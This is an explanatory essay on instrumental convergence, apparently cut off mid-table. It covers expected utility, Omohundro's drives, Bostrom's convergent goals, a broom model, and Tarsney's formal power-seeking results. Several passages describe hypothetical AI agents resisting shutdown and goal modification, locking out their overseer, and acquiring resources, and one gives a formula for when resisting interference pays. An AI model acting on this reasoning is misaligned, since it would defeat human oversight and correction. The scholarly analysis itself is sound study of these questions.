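# Why expected-utility maximisers may seek more capability: chances of failure, bounded goals and goals about the world

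## Utility, goals and the claim about capability

An expected-utility maximiser is an agent that assigns a number to every outcome its actions might lead to, weights each number by how likely that outcome is, and takes the action with the highest average. Economists and philosophers have used this idea as a model of rational choice since at least the 1940s. More recently, several writers on artificial intelligence have argued that a sufficiently intelligent agent of this kind would try to gain resources, knowledge and computing power, and would resist being switched off, almost regardless of its final goal. On this view, even a machine whose only goal was to play chess or make paperclips would behave this way. The claim is called instrumental convergence, and it rests on a few ideas from decision theory.

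### Expected utility

A utility function assigns to each possible outcome a number that represents how strongly the agent prefers it. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as a 60 per cent chance of one thing and a 40 per cent chance of another. Most real actions are lotteries in this sense, since the agent cannot be sure what will come of them. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of its possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities. For an action A,

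EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, and U(o) is the utility of each.

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker decides whether to carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Staying dry while carrying an umbrella has a utility of 5, getting wet has 0, and staying dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella gives a utility of 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home gives an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take the umbrella.

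Suppose now that the three utilities are 4, 2 and 8. The walker ranks the outcomes as before, but taking the umbrella yields 4 and leaving it yields 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker leaves it. The choice changes because the utilities are spaced differently. Carrying the umbrella was originally halfway between the worst outcome and the best, but it is now only a third of the way up, and a 40 per cent chance of the best outcome is worth more than that.

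Lotteries also provide a way to measure how far apart the options are on the utility scale. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can adjust the odds of a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam until it seems to this person exactly as good as a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is three quarters, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. The same preferences can be described by setting Amsterdam at 0, Bangkok at 0.75 and Cardiff at 1, or by setting them at 1, 4 and 5.

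So multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, doesn't change any choice. If we multiply the walker's original utilities by 4 and add 1, the umbrella still wins, by 21 to 17 instead of 5 to 4. Outcomes therefore have no absolute utility. An agent that assigns a million units to each paperclip is no keener on paperclips than one that assigns a millionth of a unit, as long as everything else in the two utility functions is in the same proportion. Any argument that relies on the absolute size of an agent's utilities contains a mistake.

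In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard argument for why preferences should fit this pattern. They proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if they meet four conditions. The agent can compare any two options. Its preferences do not run in circles. For any option that ranks between a better and a worse one, some lottery over those two is exactly as good. Replacing one prize in a lottery with a prize the agent likes at least as much never makes the lottery worse. People often violate the last condition in experiments and everyday choices, and philosophers dispute whether they are wrong to do so.

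None of the four conditions concerns what the outcomes are. An agent can maximise expected utility whether it cares about charity, chess or keeping a single button pressed for as long as possible. Some philosophers want to limit what an agent may reasonably care about, because otherwise one can make almost any behaviour count as rational by redescribing the outcomes. The standard theory includes no such limits, so nobody can work out what an agent wants just from knowing that it maximises expected utility.

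### Final and instrumental goals

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with a final goal. Moral philosophers make the same distinction about value. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, describe final value as the value a thing has as an end, not for the sake of something else. In expected utility theory, utilities belong to outcomes. Preferences among actions are instrumental, and the agent derives them from the outcomes and their probabilities.

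An instrumental goal therefore needs no entry of its own in the utility function. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates this with air travel. Everyone on a plane has a ticket because they wanted to get somewhere, not because they have an independent urge to buy tickets. For the same reason, an agent drops an instrumental goal when it no longer serves the final goal. A strong chess program protects its pawns in most positions but gives one up when the sacrifice offers the best chance of checkmate. Humans fit this pattern less well because evolution has given them curiosity as a separate motive, and they often seek knowledge that serves no further purpose.

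### Omohundro's drives

The claim about capability took its present form in Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives*, which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro posted in November 2007 and published in a conference volume in February 2008. By a "drive" he meant a tendency that will be present in a system unless something explicitly counteracts it. Sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design, he argued, would tend to:

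- model their own operation and improve themselves;
- clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions;
- approximate rational economic behaviour;
- protect their utility functions from modification, and the systems that measure utility from corruption;
- protect themselves from harm;
- acquire resources and use them efficiently.

Omohundro's recurring example is a chess robot. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a presentation of the paper, he pointed out that a robot plays no more chess once it is turned off, so being turned off has very low utility for it and it will act to prevent that. A better search algorithm would improve every later game, so the robot also has reason to rewrite itself. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro added that the robot could use money to buy chess books and tutors, and that it would resist an engineer who tried to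 make it care about checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. Its utility function gives no weight to the people it might harm.

Omohundro's list of drives varies between papers. *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007) lists four: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. The 2013 version lists self-protection, resource acquisition, efficiency and self-improvement. Self-protection, resource acquisition and the efficient use of resources appear in every version.

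Omohundro also gave a reason to expect advanced systems to be expected-utility maximisers. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel. Rivals can profit from such flaws, and competition tends to remove the ones they exploit. He argued that a system able to inspect and redesign itself would also remove flaws that nobody had exploited yet.

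Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *AI prediction case study 5*, split this position into a weak claim, that a generic AI could end up with these drives, and a strong claim, that it very likely would. They accept the weak claim as nearly certain, but think the strong claim needs assumptions that Omohundro did not defend. An agent that others could exploit in theory may lose very little in practice, as is the case for most people. An agent that is not yet a maximiser might also judge it dangerous to become one, since a maximiser sacrifices whatever its utility function leaves out. Many people also turn down power and show no interest in improving their own rationality.

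People are not expected-utility maximisers, as the three critics observe. People's lack of ambition is therefore a reason to doubt that every intelligent agent becomes one. It is weak evidence about how an agent that did maximise expected utility would behave, and that question can be studied separately.

### Bostrom's five categories

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the conditional claim its usual wording. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defines an instrumental value as convergent if attaining it would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across a wide range of final goals and circumstances. Many intelligent agents are then likely to pursue it. Bostrom avoided the word "drive", which suggests an inner urge. He remarked that few people feel a drive to fill in their tax return, although most have good instrumental reasons to do it.

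Bostrom named five categories of instrumental goals, beginning with self-preservation. An agent with a goal that extends into the future can usually do more to achieve it by continuing to exist, even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. The same reasoning applies to modest goals, and an article in Scientific American uses it for a robot whose only order is to fetch coffee.

Goal-content integrity means keeping one's final goals as they are. An agent is more likely to serve its present goals next year if it still has them then. Bostrom considers this more basic than survival for software, because a program that can copy itself loses little when one copy stops, as long as another carries on with the same goal. In some cases, though, an agent might change its final goals. It might adopt promise-keeping as a final goal so that others trust it enough to make deals, or discard a part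 of its utility function that takes more storage than its likely value justifies.

Cognitive enhancement includes both better reasoning and more information, which can be useful for similar reasons. In the standard formal model, information never has negative value, but it has no value if it could not change any decision. In practice, thinking and learning also take time and effort, and an agent with reliable expert advice may need little intelligence of its own. Bostrom's example of an animal that cuts back on cognition is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain.

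Bostrom's two remaining categories are technological perfection, meaning more efficient ways to turn inputs into things the agent values, and resource acquisition. Given mature technology, matter and energy can serve almost any purpose. Even an agent that cared only about one small region of space could use distant resources to compute better plans for that region and build stronger defences around it. Without such technology, expansion may take too many resources to be worthwhile, and an agent that arrives after its rivals have claimed everything may have nothing left to acquire.

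Under most of these qualifications, the agent still has a reason to gain the thing in question, but whether it acts on that reason depends on how much doing so would set back its own goal.

"Capability" is shorthand for most of what Omohundro and Bostrom list. It means anything that widens the range of outcomes an agent can bring about or raises its chance of success: information, resources, reasoning ability, technology and continued operation. Four of Bostrom's categories fit this definition, but goal-content integrity fits only loosely, because an agent that stops others from rewriting its goals can do no more than it could before. It has only made its later efforts more likely to serve its current goal. The same is true of Omohundro's drives to clarify and protect the utility function.

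Bostrom did not specify how wide a "wide range" of goals must be. Arbital offers a rough test: a class of strategies is convergent if, for at least 90 per cent of the workable utility functions that a short computer program can express, the best available plan seems to fall within that class. The figure is arbitrary, as the article acknowledges, and the test relies on intuition rather than proof. The test allows exceptions, so a single goal that is better served by staying weak does not refute a claim of convergence. It also requires a strategy to be better than the alternatives, not just helpful. A $20,000 plane ticket would get a traveller to San Francisco, but a traveller with other uses for the money would buy a $400 ticket instead. To show that gaining capability is convergent, one has to show that it beats the alternatives for most goals, which is much harder than showing that it beats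 doing nothing.

Bostrom paired this claim with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's level of intelligence places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be. Even a brilliant agent might want only to count the grains of sand on a beach. If the thesis is right, we can't infer an agent's final goal from its intelligence, and a general prediction about intelligent agents has to hold across very different final goals. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, treats the thesis as one of the two cornerstones of a single theory.

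Whether the claim holds for a particular agent depends on three questions. The first is when a chance of failure gives the agent a reason to gain capability. Intuitively, it does whenever more capability would make failure less likely without unacceptable drawbacks, but that answer needs spelling out. The second is whether a ceiling on the utility function or a limit on the task itself removes the reason. Bostrom thought that even an agent told to make just 32 paperclips might go on acquiring resources. The third is whether it matters what the goal is about. The chess robot's goal is to win games in the outside world, whereas an agent that cared only about its own reward signal, or only about how it acts, might have much less use for power over anything else.

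## How a chance of failure becomes a reason to gain capability

In the Disney film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water, and the broom keeps fetching pails after the cauldron is full. Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used the scene to show how an expected-utility maximiser could go to extremes over a modest task. Suppose the broom assigns a utility of 1 to a full cauldron and 0 to anything else. After pouring in plenty of water, it is 99.9 per cent sure that the cauldron is full, but there may be a slow leak, or "full" may mean slightly above the brim. If the broom has spare pails and no other use for them, it makes another trip to the well because doing so raises its expected utility by a tiny amount.

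The broom gets no extra utility for extra water. It keeps working because of the residual chance of failure, which is the probability that an agent's best current plan will fail. Anything that lowers this probability is useful to the broom, including more pails, information about leaks, and a lock that keeps Mickey out of the room.

### A model of the trade-off

Let c be the agent's capability, p(c) its chance of success when it makes the best use of that capability, and k(c) the cost of acquiring it. Success is worth 1 and failure 0, so

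EU(c) = p(c) × 1 + (1 − p(c)) × 0 − k(c) = p(c) − k(c).

The agent does better with more capability as long as p rises by more than k. Costs are in the same units as utility, so a cost of 0.02 is as bad for the agent as losing two percentage points of its chance of success. The broom cares only about the cauldron, so something counts as a cost for it only if it makes a full cauldron less likely, as wearing out a pail might. An agent with other concerns might also count a wet floor as a cost.

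Suppose that making each improvement subtracts 0.02 from the broom's utility. Raising the chance of success from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 0.09 to its expected utility, for a net gain of 0.07, so the broom makes the improvement. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 would add only 0.009, so it stops at 0.99. Even making success certain would not be worthwhile from there, because it would add only 0.01. If improvements subtract nothing, however, any gain is enough, and the broom continues past 0.999.

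A capability sometimes brings no benefit until it is complete. Half a well yields no water, so the first day of digging adds nothing to p and seems wasteful on its own. An agent that compares whole plans will still dig if the finished well is worth more than all the digging.

Trying to gain capability can also go badly wrong. The broom might fall down the well while reaching for a bigger pail. Let p0 be its chance of success if it makes no attempt, p1 its chance after an attempt that works, and r the probability that the attempt ends in total failure. Leaving other costs aside, the attempt pays only if

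(1 − r) × p1 > p0, or equivalently r < 1 − p0/p1.

Agents have far more reason to gamble when their current plans are poor. To justify an attempt to raise the chance of success from 0.90 to 0.99, the risk of ruin, r, must be below about 0.091. For a rise from 0.99 to 0.999, r must be below about 0.009, so a broom that already has a 99 per cent chance of success should refuse even a 1 per cent risk of ruin. A broom with only a 10 per cent chance of success should accept a risk of almost 90 per cent if the attempt could raise that chance to 99 per cent.

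Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, state the comparison more generally. An action has instrumental value when a course of action that includes it has a higher expected value than an alternative starting from the same point, after counting the costs of both. They warn against inferring instrumental value from what successful agents have in common. For example, brooms that fill their cauldrons may end up wetter than brooms that fail, but soaking itself does not improve a broom's chances of filling its cauldron.

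Most goals can be achieved in part, and the model extends to them. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, considers agents with any finite set of outcomes and treats their utilities as numbers between 0 and 1. On that scale, a partial success, like the trip to Bangkok, is worth as much as some chance of the best outcome, so we can read p(c) as the highest expected utility the agent can reach with capability c.

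### Information

Different kinds of capability raise p by different routes, and information does so without changing anything in the outside world.

Suppose the broom thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the cauldron is cracked. If it pours at once, it succeeds unless the cauldron is cracked. If it patches the cauldron first, it succeeds 90 per cent of the time with a cracked cauldron but only half the time with a sound one, because hammering a patch onto sound metal often splits it. The table shows how much each possibility contributes to the broom's chance of success.

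| Plan | Cauldron sound (probability 0.9) | Cauldron cracked (probability 0.1) | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pour at once | 0.9 × 1 = 0.90 | 0.1 × 0 = 0 | 0.90 |
| Patch, then pour | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Look, then choose | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.99 |

If the broom doesn't look first, its best plan is to pour at once, which has a 0.90 chance of success. Looking first lets it use the better plan in each case, which raises that chance to 0.99. The broom should therefore look first as long as the drawbacks of looking would reduce its chance of success by less than the 0.09 it gains.

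The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a free observation never lowers the expected utility of an agent that will make good use of it. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof and traces earlier versions to Frank Ramsey, Janina Hosiasson and Leonard Savage. Let H_i be the possible states of the world, E_k the possible results of the observation, and u_ij the utility of act j in state H_i. Then define

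f(j, k) = Σ_i P(H_i) × P(E_k given H_i) × u_ij.

Here f(j, k) is what act j contributes to expected utility through result k, as in the cells of the table. An agent that doesn't look must choose one act for all results, so it can get at most the maximum over j of Σ_k f(j, k). An agent that looks can choose a separate act for each result, so it can get Σ_k of the maximum over j of f(j, k). The second amount can't be smaller, because the agent that looks could ignore the result and choose the act it would have chosen without looking. The two amounts are equal if the same act is best whatever the result.

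Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare the agent to a government that wants to maximise total income after tax. If the government can pick the best tax regime for each American state, the total will be at least as high as under any single regime for the whole country. They also stress that "free" information must take no money or time and displace no other opportunities, so the theorem gives nobody a reason to read everything ever written on a subject before writing a paper about it.

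The theorem also assumes that observing something does not spoil it. As a counterexample, Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure. The agent must also expect to update its beliefs correctly and then choose the best act. Skyrms shows that the result fails for evidential decision theory, which values an act partly as a sign of what is already the case. He imagines an experimenter who has hidden a million dollars in a box only if she predicted that the player would leave a second, smaller prize alone. A player who follows evidential decision theory would refuse a free look inside the box, because the player expects to take both prizes after looking, whatever the box contains, and regards that as bad news about the million.

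Ahmed and Salow describe a counterexample that doesn't depend on this theory. Someone glances at an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in any of 60 directions, and the glance narrows the possibilities to three neighbouring positions. If the hand points at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54. Two of the three are even, so the observer concludes that the number is probably even, when it is odd. The glance misleads in the same way at every position. If a bet on "odd" or "even" costs 60 cents and pays a dollar, an observer who looks first will always buy the losing bet, and would have done better not to look. The example assumes that people can have evidence without knowing exactly what that evidence is, which some philosophers dispute. An observer who knew which three positions the glance had left could work out that the hand was on the middle one.

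These exceptions are rare for an ordinary maximiser with reliable sensors, and the time and resources that looking takes matter much more. If looking took so long that the broom missed its deadline, the theorem would not apply.

### Computation

Thinking raises p by helping the agent find a better plan among those already available to it. A broom with a perfect description of the cauldron may still not have worked out that two half-full pails are easier to carry than one full one. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald defined the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the agent's decision, minus the loss from the time and computing power used. *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains that this value includes the gains and losses from any further computations the first one leads to. A calculation that doesn't improve the decision by itself can therefore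 be worth doing if it shows the agent what to calculate next.

A rational agent performs the most valuable computation available and, according to *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024), stops thinking and acts once no computation has a positive value. The broom's stopping rule for pails works the same way. Faster hardware shortens each computation, so the agent can do some calculations that it previously had to skip. For an agent that must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado, speed may matter more than anything else, because even the best evacuation plan is worthless if it arrives after the storm.

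Extra computing power does not help an agent if further thought could not change its decision. It also helps little if the problem is a lack of data, since the broom cannot work out whether a cauldron it has never seen is cracked, however much it calculates.

### Spare resources

Resources let an agent try again. If a single attempt to fill the cauldron fails one time in ten, and the broom has enough pails and time for a second, independent attempt, both fail only one time in a hundred, so the chance of success rises from 0.90 to 0.99. A third independent attempt raises it to 0.999. Each new attempt adds a tenth as much to the chance of success as the one before.

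These figures depend on the attempts failing for unrelated reasons. If there is a 0.5 per cent chance that the well is dry, the broom can't raise its chance of success above 0.995, no matter how many pails it has. To do better, it needs a second well. An agent that gains nothing from more of one resource may therefore still have reason to acquire another kind. As its chance of success rises, it has to guard against increasingly unlikely causes of failure. Bostrom lists backup systems among the projects that could use more than a planet's worth of material.

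### Protection from interference

In the film, Mickey tries and fails to stop the broom. Suppose that s is the chance that nobody interferes, and q is the broom's chance of success if nobody does. If interference always ruins the task, the broom's overall chance of success is p = s × q. With s at 0.95 and q at 0.90, the broom succeeds 85.5 per cent of the time. Removing the threat of interference would add 4.5 percentage points, but raising q to 0.999 would add about 9.4. Once q is 0.999, nearly all the remaining risk comes from interference. The better an agent becomes at the task, the larger the share of its failures caused by people stopping it.

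Like Omohundro's chess robot, the broom therefore has a reason to avoid being stopped. But resisting is risky, because people who would have left the broom alone may smash it if they find it barring the door. If an attempt to resist either removes the threat completely or ends in total failure, the rule for risky attempts becomes r < 1 − s. With s at 0.95, resisting is worthwhile only if the chance of total failure is below 5 per cent. Sienicki and Sienicki add that an agent may have no reason to keep running, for instance if it has finished its task or another system will take over.

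### When the reason exists

The broom has a reason to gain a capability if it might otherwise fail, the capability would make failure less likely, and no other use of the same effort would do more for its goal. A chess player who can checkmate on the next move gains nothing from a better search algorithm, because the game is already won. But almost any goal in the physical world leaves some chance of failure. Even when the cauldron is full, the broom can't be completely certain of that, so it could keep checking.

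A new capability can also make failure more likely. In Bostrom's example, a world government that isn't sure it will remain stable may avoid developing technologies that would make rebellion easier, even if they have good uses.

Agents also often have something better to do than gain capability. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines an artificial agent called Sia whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Sia could make itself more intelligent or stockpile resources first, but that would delay the milk. The delay wouldn't matter to an agent that had the same errand but was in no hurry.

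### Useful to have and worth pursuing

A free gain in capability can't harm an agent that chooses well. Sienicki and Sienicki give a simple version of this result. If an agent gets new options without giving up anything for them, and the old ones remain available and keep their value, the best expected value it can reach doesn't fall, because it can still do whatever it would have done before. Good's theorem works in the same way, since looking before choosing adds options without removing any.

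The result gives almost no basis for predicting behaviour. Gallow observes that birthday candles and the ability to dance the Macarena are also useful if getting them has no downside, but nobody concludes that advanced AI will seek either. In practice, acquiring capability takes time, and may provoke rivals or change the agent's surroundings for the worse. Even having more options has a downside, because the agent has to go through them.

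Gallow separates two claims that Bostrom's thesis joins with the word "implying". The first is that an agent would probably benefit from having resources, technology and so on. The second is that it would probably be rational for the agent to pursue them. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth and he would probably fail. Saying that an AI "will be incentivised" to gain resources could mean either claim, and Gallow complains that people defend the first, which is easier to defend, and then draw conclusions from the second.

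A bigger pail can be worth having even when it isn't worth searching for. Suppose one would raise the broom's chance of success from 0.90 to 0.99, but searching for it lowers expected utility by 0.02 and succeeds only a fifth of the time. Having the pail is worth 0.09, so the search is worth 0.2 × 0.09 = 0.018. That is less than the 0.02 lost by searching, so the broom should start pouring with the pail it has.

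Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, draws a similar distinction between Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them. Goal Pursuit is harder to establish because agents usually have several goals and won't sacrifice all the others for one. Thorstad says he has plenty of uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. He adds that an argument for catastrophe would have to show that agents will seek power on an enormous scale.

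In the model, Thorstad's scruples are part of k, and they weigh heavily against robbery however much the money would raise his chance of achieving his other goals. The broom has no scruples, so it would rob a bank if doing so made a full cauldron more likely, after allowing for the risk of capture and for anything better it could do with the time. Thorstad's objection is therefore a strong one to claims about intelligent agents in general, but it has little force when the claim is only about agents with a single narrow goal.

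Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, doubts an earlier step. Bostrom's argument relies on the idea that acquiring resources "promotes" almost any goal, so it needs an account of what promotion is. Sharadin argues that neither accounts based on probability nor accounts based on how well an action fits a goal support the conclusion that almost any superintelligent agent has a reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources. The p(c) model avoids part of this dispute because it compares an agent's options with one another, which doesn't require a general account of promotion. But it can't show that acquiring extreme amounts of resources is the best option for most goals, since that depends on what the goals are and what else the agent could do.

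Some people reply to Gallow that a superintelligent agent could acquire resources and technology with much less effort than humans, and so would more often think them worth acquiring. Bostrom gives a reason to expect that very little effort would be needed. An agent that could build a self-copying space probe could settle a large part of the observable universe by launching one successful probe, provided nobody else lives there. He thinks acquiring further resources would take less and less effort, so an agent might keep acquiring them indefinitely even if each addition were worth much less than the last.

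For the broom to keep improving its chance of success, the utility it gives up for each improvement must fall as fast as the benefit. Suppose greater skill reduces that loss from 0.02 to 0.002 per improvement. The broom will now go from 0.99 to 0.999, which is worth 0.009, but not from 0.999 to 0.9999, which is worth 0.0009. The tenfold reduction therefore justifies one more improvement. The greater skill may also have raised the broom's chance of success directly, which leaves less for new resources to add.

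Gallow answers the reply by saying that a cost is something an agent doesn't want. Assuming that acquiring capability would have little cost for a superintelligent agent therefore means assuming something about its desires. Anyone who accepts the orthogonality thesis, which says that we can infer almost nothing about an agent's final goals from its intelligence, should be wary of that assumption.

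The answer is right about agents in general, but it doesn't protect the broom's surroundings. An agent that wants the Moon left as it is would object to mining it just as much with excellent machines as with poor ones. Greater ability does still reduce the time, energy and material that an acquisition takes, whatever the agent wants. The broom minds spending these only when they could have helped to fill the cauldron, so getting better at acquiring things gives it less reason not to acquire them.

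## How many goals favour capability: results from decision theory

If we know an agent's final goal, we can calculate whether it should seek more capability. Instrumental convergence, however, is a claim about agents whose final goals are unknown. Philosophers have tested it by modelling the unknown goal as a randomly drawn utility function, assuming that the agent maximises expected utility, and calculating how likely it is to choose each option.

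Suppose Mickey finds an enchanted broom and doesn't know what the spell was for. The cauldron might end up full, half full or empty. The broom might assign these outcomes utilities of 1, 0.4 and 0, or it might assign them 0, 1 and 0.4. If most of the possible utility functions, weighted by probability, favour getting a bigger pail, Mickey should expect the broom to get one.

How many goals favour capability depends on how the goals are randomly drawn. Tarsney concludes that power, on some natural definitions, is a convergent instrumental goal. Gallow finds a few tendencies that hold across random goals, but no general tendency to acquire resources or improve oneself.

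Neither Tarsney nor Thorstad thinks that AI developers choose goals at random. Tarsney says he has not argued that the goals of real AI agents will be close to random. Thorstad objects that an agent with one set of values may not have been equally likely to end up with the same values assigned to different outcomes, because training pushes it toward some values and away from others. The random draw shows what rationality alone implies about an agent's behaviour, without any facts about how people built it.

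### Tarsney's random agent

Tarsney places the agent in a decision tree, a branching diagram of choices and chance events in which every path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes, with at least three outcomes in total. A strategy specifies what the agent does at every choice it might face, and each strategy produces a lottery over the outcomes. At any position in the tree, the agent can still get some set of lotteries, and the position is worth as much to it as the best lottery in that set. This value is p(c) again, with capability now described as a set of lotteries.

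The random draw has to meet three conditions:

- **Symmetry.** Swapping utilities between outcomes makes a utility function neither more nor less likely. Mickey must think a broom with utilities of 1, 0.4 and 0 exactly as likely as one with 0.4, 0 and 1.
- **Regularity.** The draw excludes no range of utility functions in advance. If we plot each utility function for n outcomes as a point in an n-dimensional cube with sides from 0 to 1, every region of the cube that has any volume must have a positive probability.
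- **Non-uniformity.** The probability that the agent values all outcomes equally is zero, since such a system would in effect have no goal.

Tarsney assumes nothing else about the draw. The utilities of different outcomes may be correlated, and high utilities may be rarer than low ones. A result has to hold for every draw that meets the three conditions.

He then considers an agent choosing between two positions, one of which ranks higher on some scale, such as how much power it offers. The ranking is weakly convergent if a random agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher position as the lower one, strictly convergent if it is always more likely to choose the higher one, and absolutely convergent if it chooses the higher one with probability 1. An agent that values both positions equally picks one at random.

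### Power as a wider range of lotteries

Tarsney defines power as the ability to influence the probabilities of outcomes, so an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. He makes "wider" precise in four ways, none of which refers to what the agent wants.

The simplest way to compare the power of two positions is by inclusion. One position offers more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. Suppose the cauldron behind the left-hand door will certainly end up half full, while behind the right-hand door the broom can choose between half full and full. By symmetry, half of all brooms with random preferences prefer full to half full, leaving aside any that value the two equally. These brooms all go right. The others gain nothing from the extra choice and pick a door at random, so half of them go right too. In total, three quarters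 of the brooms go right.

Proposition 1 states that ranking by inclusion is strictly but not absolutely convergent. No agent loses by having the larger set, because it can still choose its favourite lottery from the smaller set. The proof must also show that some agents gain. If the larger set contains a lottery that an agent can't reproduce by randomising among the lotteries in the smaller set, a theorem of geometry guarantees that some utility function ranks it above all of them. Slightly different utility functions do too, and regularity gives these functions together a positive probability.

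Interiority is a stricter comparison. With three outcomes, we can draw every lottery as a point in a triangle whose corners stand for a cauldron that is certainly full, certainly half full or certainly empty. The lotteries available at a position form a region of the triangle. One position beats another by interiority if its region extends beyond the other's in every direction. For example, suppose that all three outcomes are equally likely if the broom stays put, but that in the workshop it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, with the other two at 1/4 each. Every broom that prefers some outcomes to others goes to the workshop, because there it can make its favourite more likely.

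Proposition 2 states that ranking by interiority is absolutely convergent. The agent's favourite lottery in the smaller region has room on all sides of it within the larger region. Any agent that prefers some outcomes to others can therefore do better in the larger region by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one.

An agent that gains in this way will also accept some risk. A broom that counts only a full cauldron as success raises its chance of success from 1/3 to 1/2 by going to the workshop. By the rule for risky attempts, it should go if the risk of ruin on the way is below 1 − (1/3)/(1/2), which is 1/3. A broom that counts anything except an empty cauldron as success raises its chance from 2/3 to 3/4, so it should accept a risk of up to 1/9.

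Tarsney uses the two relations to support several items on Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists. A destroyed agent can do nothing more, so it faces a single lottery. If it had survived, it could have had roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, along with other strategies. Survival therefore beats destruction by inclusion, and usually by interiority.

By the reasoning behind Good's theorem, free information can't shrink the set of lotteries, but it doesn't always enlarge it. All-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing power come closest to interiority, since they help with most things an agent might want. Tarsney considers this link more tenuous, because the assumption that any resource helps with every possible end is an idealisation.

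Both relations are very demanding. Inclusion fails if going to the workshop deprives the broom of even one lottery it could have had by staying put. An agent in a hurry to fetch milk loses such a lottery if it stops to stockpile resources first. Interiority also fails if the agent can already rule out an outcome, because a lottery that gives an outcome no chance lies on the edge of the triangle, and no region can extend past that edge. Tarsney accepts that real options will rarely if ever satisfy either relation, but he defends the results as useful idealisations, like theorems about games that repeat for ever.

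### Comparing positions with different outcomes

Many choices are between positions that lead to entirely different outcomes. Suppose the cauldron behind the left-hand door will certainly end up empty, while the right-hand door offers a choice between full and half full. Neither set of lotteries includes the other. But if we swap the labels "empty" and "full", the right-hand door offers everything the left-hand one does and more. Tarsney calls this relation permuted inclusion. If no two outcomes tie, each of the three outcomes is equally likely to be the broom's favourite, so two thirds of random brooms choose the right-hand door.

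Proposition 3 states that ranking by permuted inclusion is weakly convergent. Relabelling the outcomes cannot change the odds, because the draw treats all outcomes alike, and adding lotteries to a set cannot make its best member worse. The ranking is not strictly convergent, because the added lotteries may appeal only to agents that would have chosen the same position without them. In Tarsney's counterexample, an agent gets one lottery by going up and a choice of two by going down. With the cauldron's three outcomes, the probabilities are as follows.

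| Lottery | Full | Half full | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, steady pouring | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, careful pouring | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

The chance of an empty cauldron is the same in every row, so a broom goes up if it prefers a full cauldron and down if it prefers a half-full one. Careful pouring improves the result for brooms that go down, but it doesn't lead any other brooms to go down, so the odds remain even.

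Proposition 4 states that the ranking becomes strictly convergent if the relabelled region lies wholly inside the larger one, a relation Tarsney calls permuted interiority. The proof compares a weak position, a relabelled copy of it, and a strong position whose region surrounds the copy's. A random agent is equally likely to prefer the weak position or the copy. Every agent that prefers the copy also prefers the strong position to the weak one, because the strong position improves on the copy. Some agents prefer the weak position to the copy, but by less than the strong position improves on the copy, so they choose the strong position too. These additional agents make a random agent more likely to prefer the strong position than the weak one.

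The convergence is not absolute, because agents that care most about something that only the weak position makes likely will still choose that position. The convergence may also be slight. Apart from Proposition 2, none of these results quantifies how much more likely a random agent is to choose power. Calculating that would require knowing the exact distribution of utilities.

### Why no ranking by power is complete

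All four relations leave many pairs of positions unranked. Proposition 5 shows that no other definition of power can rank every pair and still predict what random agents will choose.

Suppose there are four outcomes. Option A lets the agent remove any one of them, which leaves the other three with a chance of 1/3 each. Option B lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 3/6, which leaves the other three at 1/6 each. The table gives the chance of a good outcome for agents that value each outcome at either 1 (good) or 0 (bad).

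| Agent's view of the outcomes | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Three good, one bad | 1 | 5/6 |
| Two good, two bad | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| One good, three bad | 1/3 | 1/2 |

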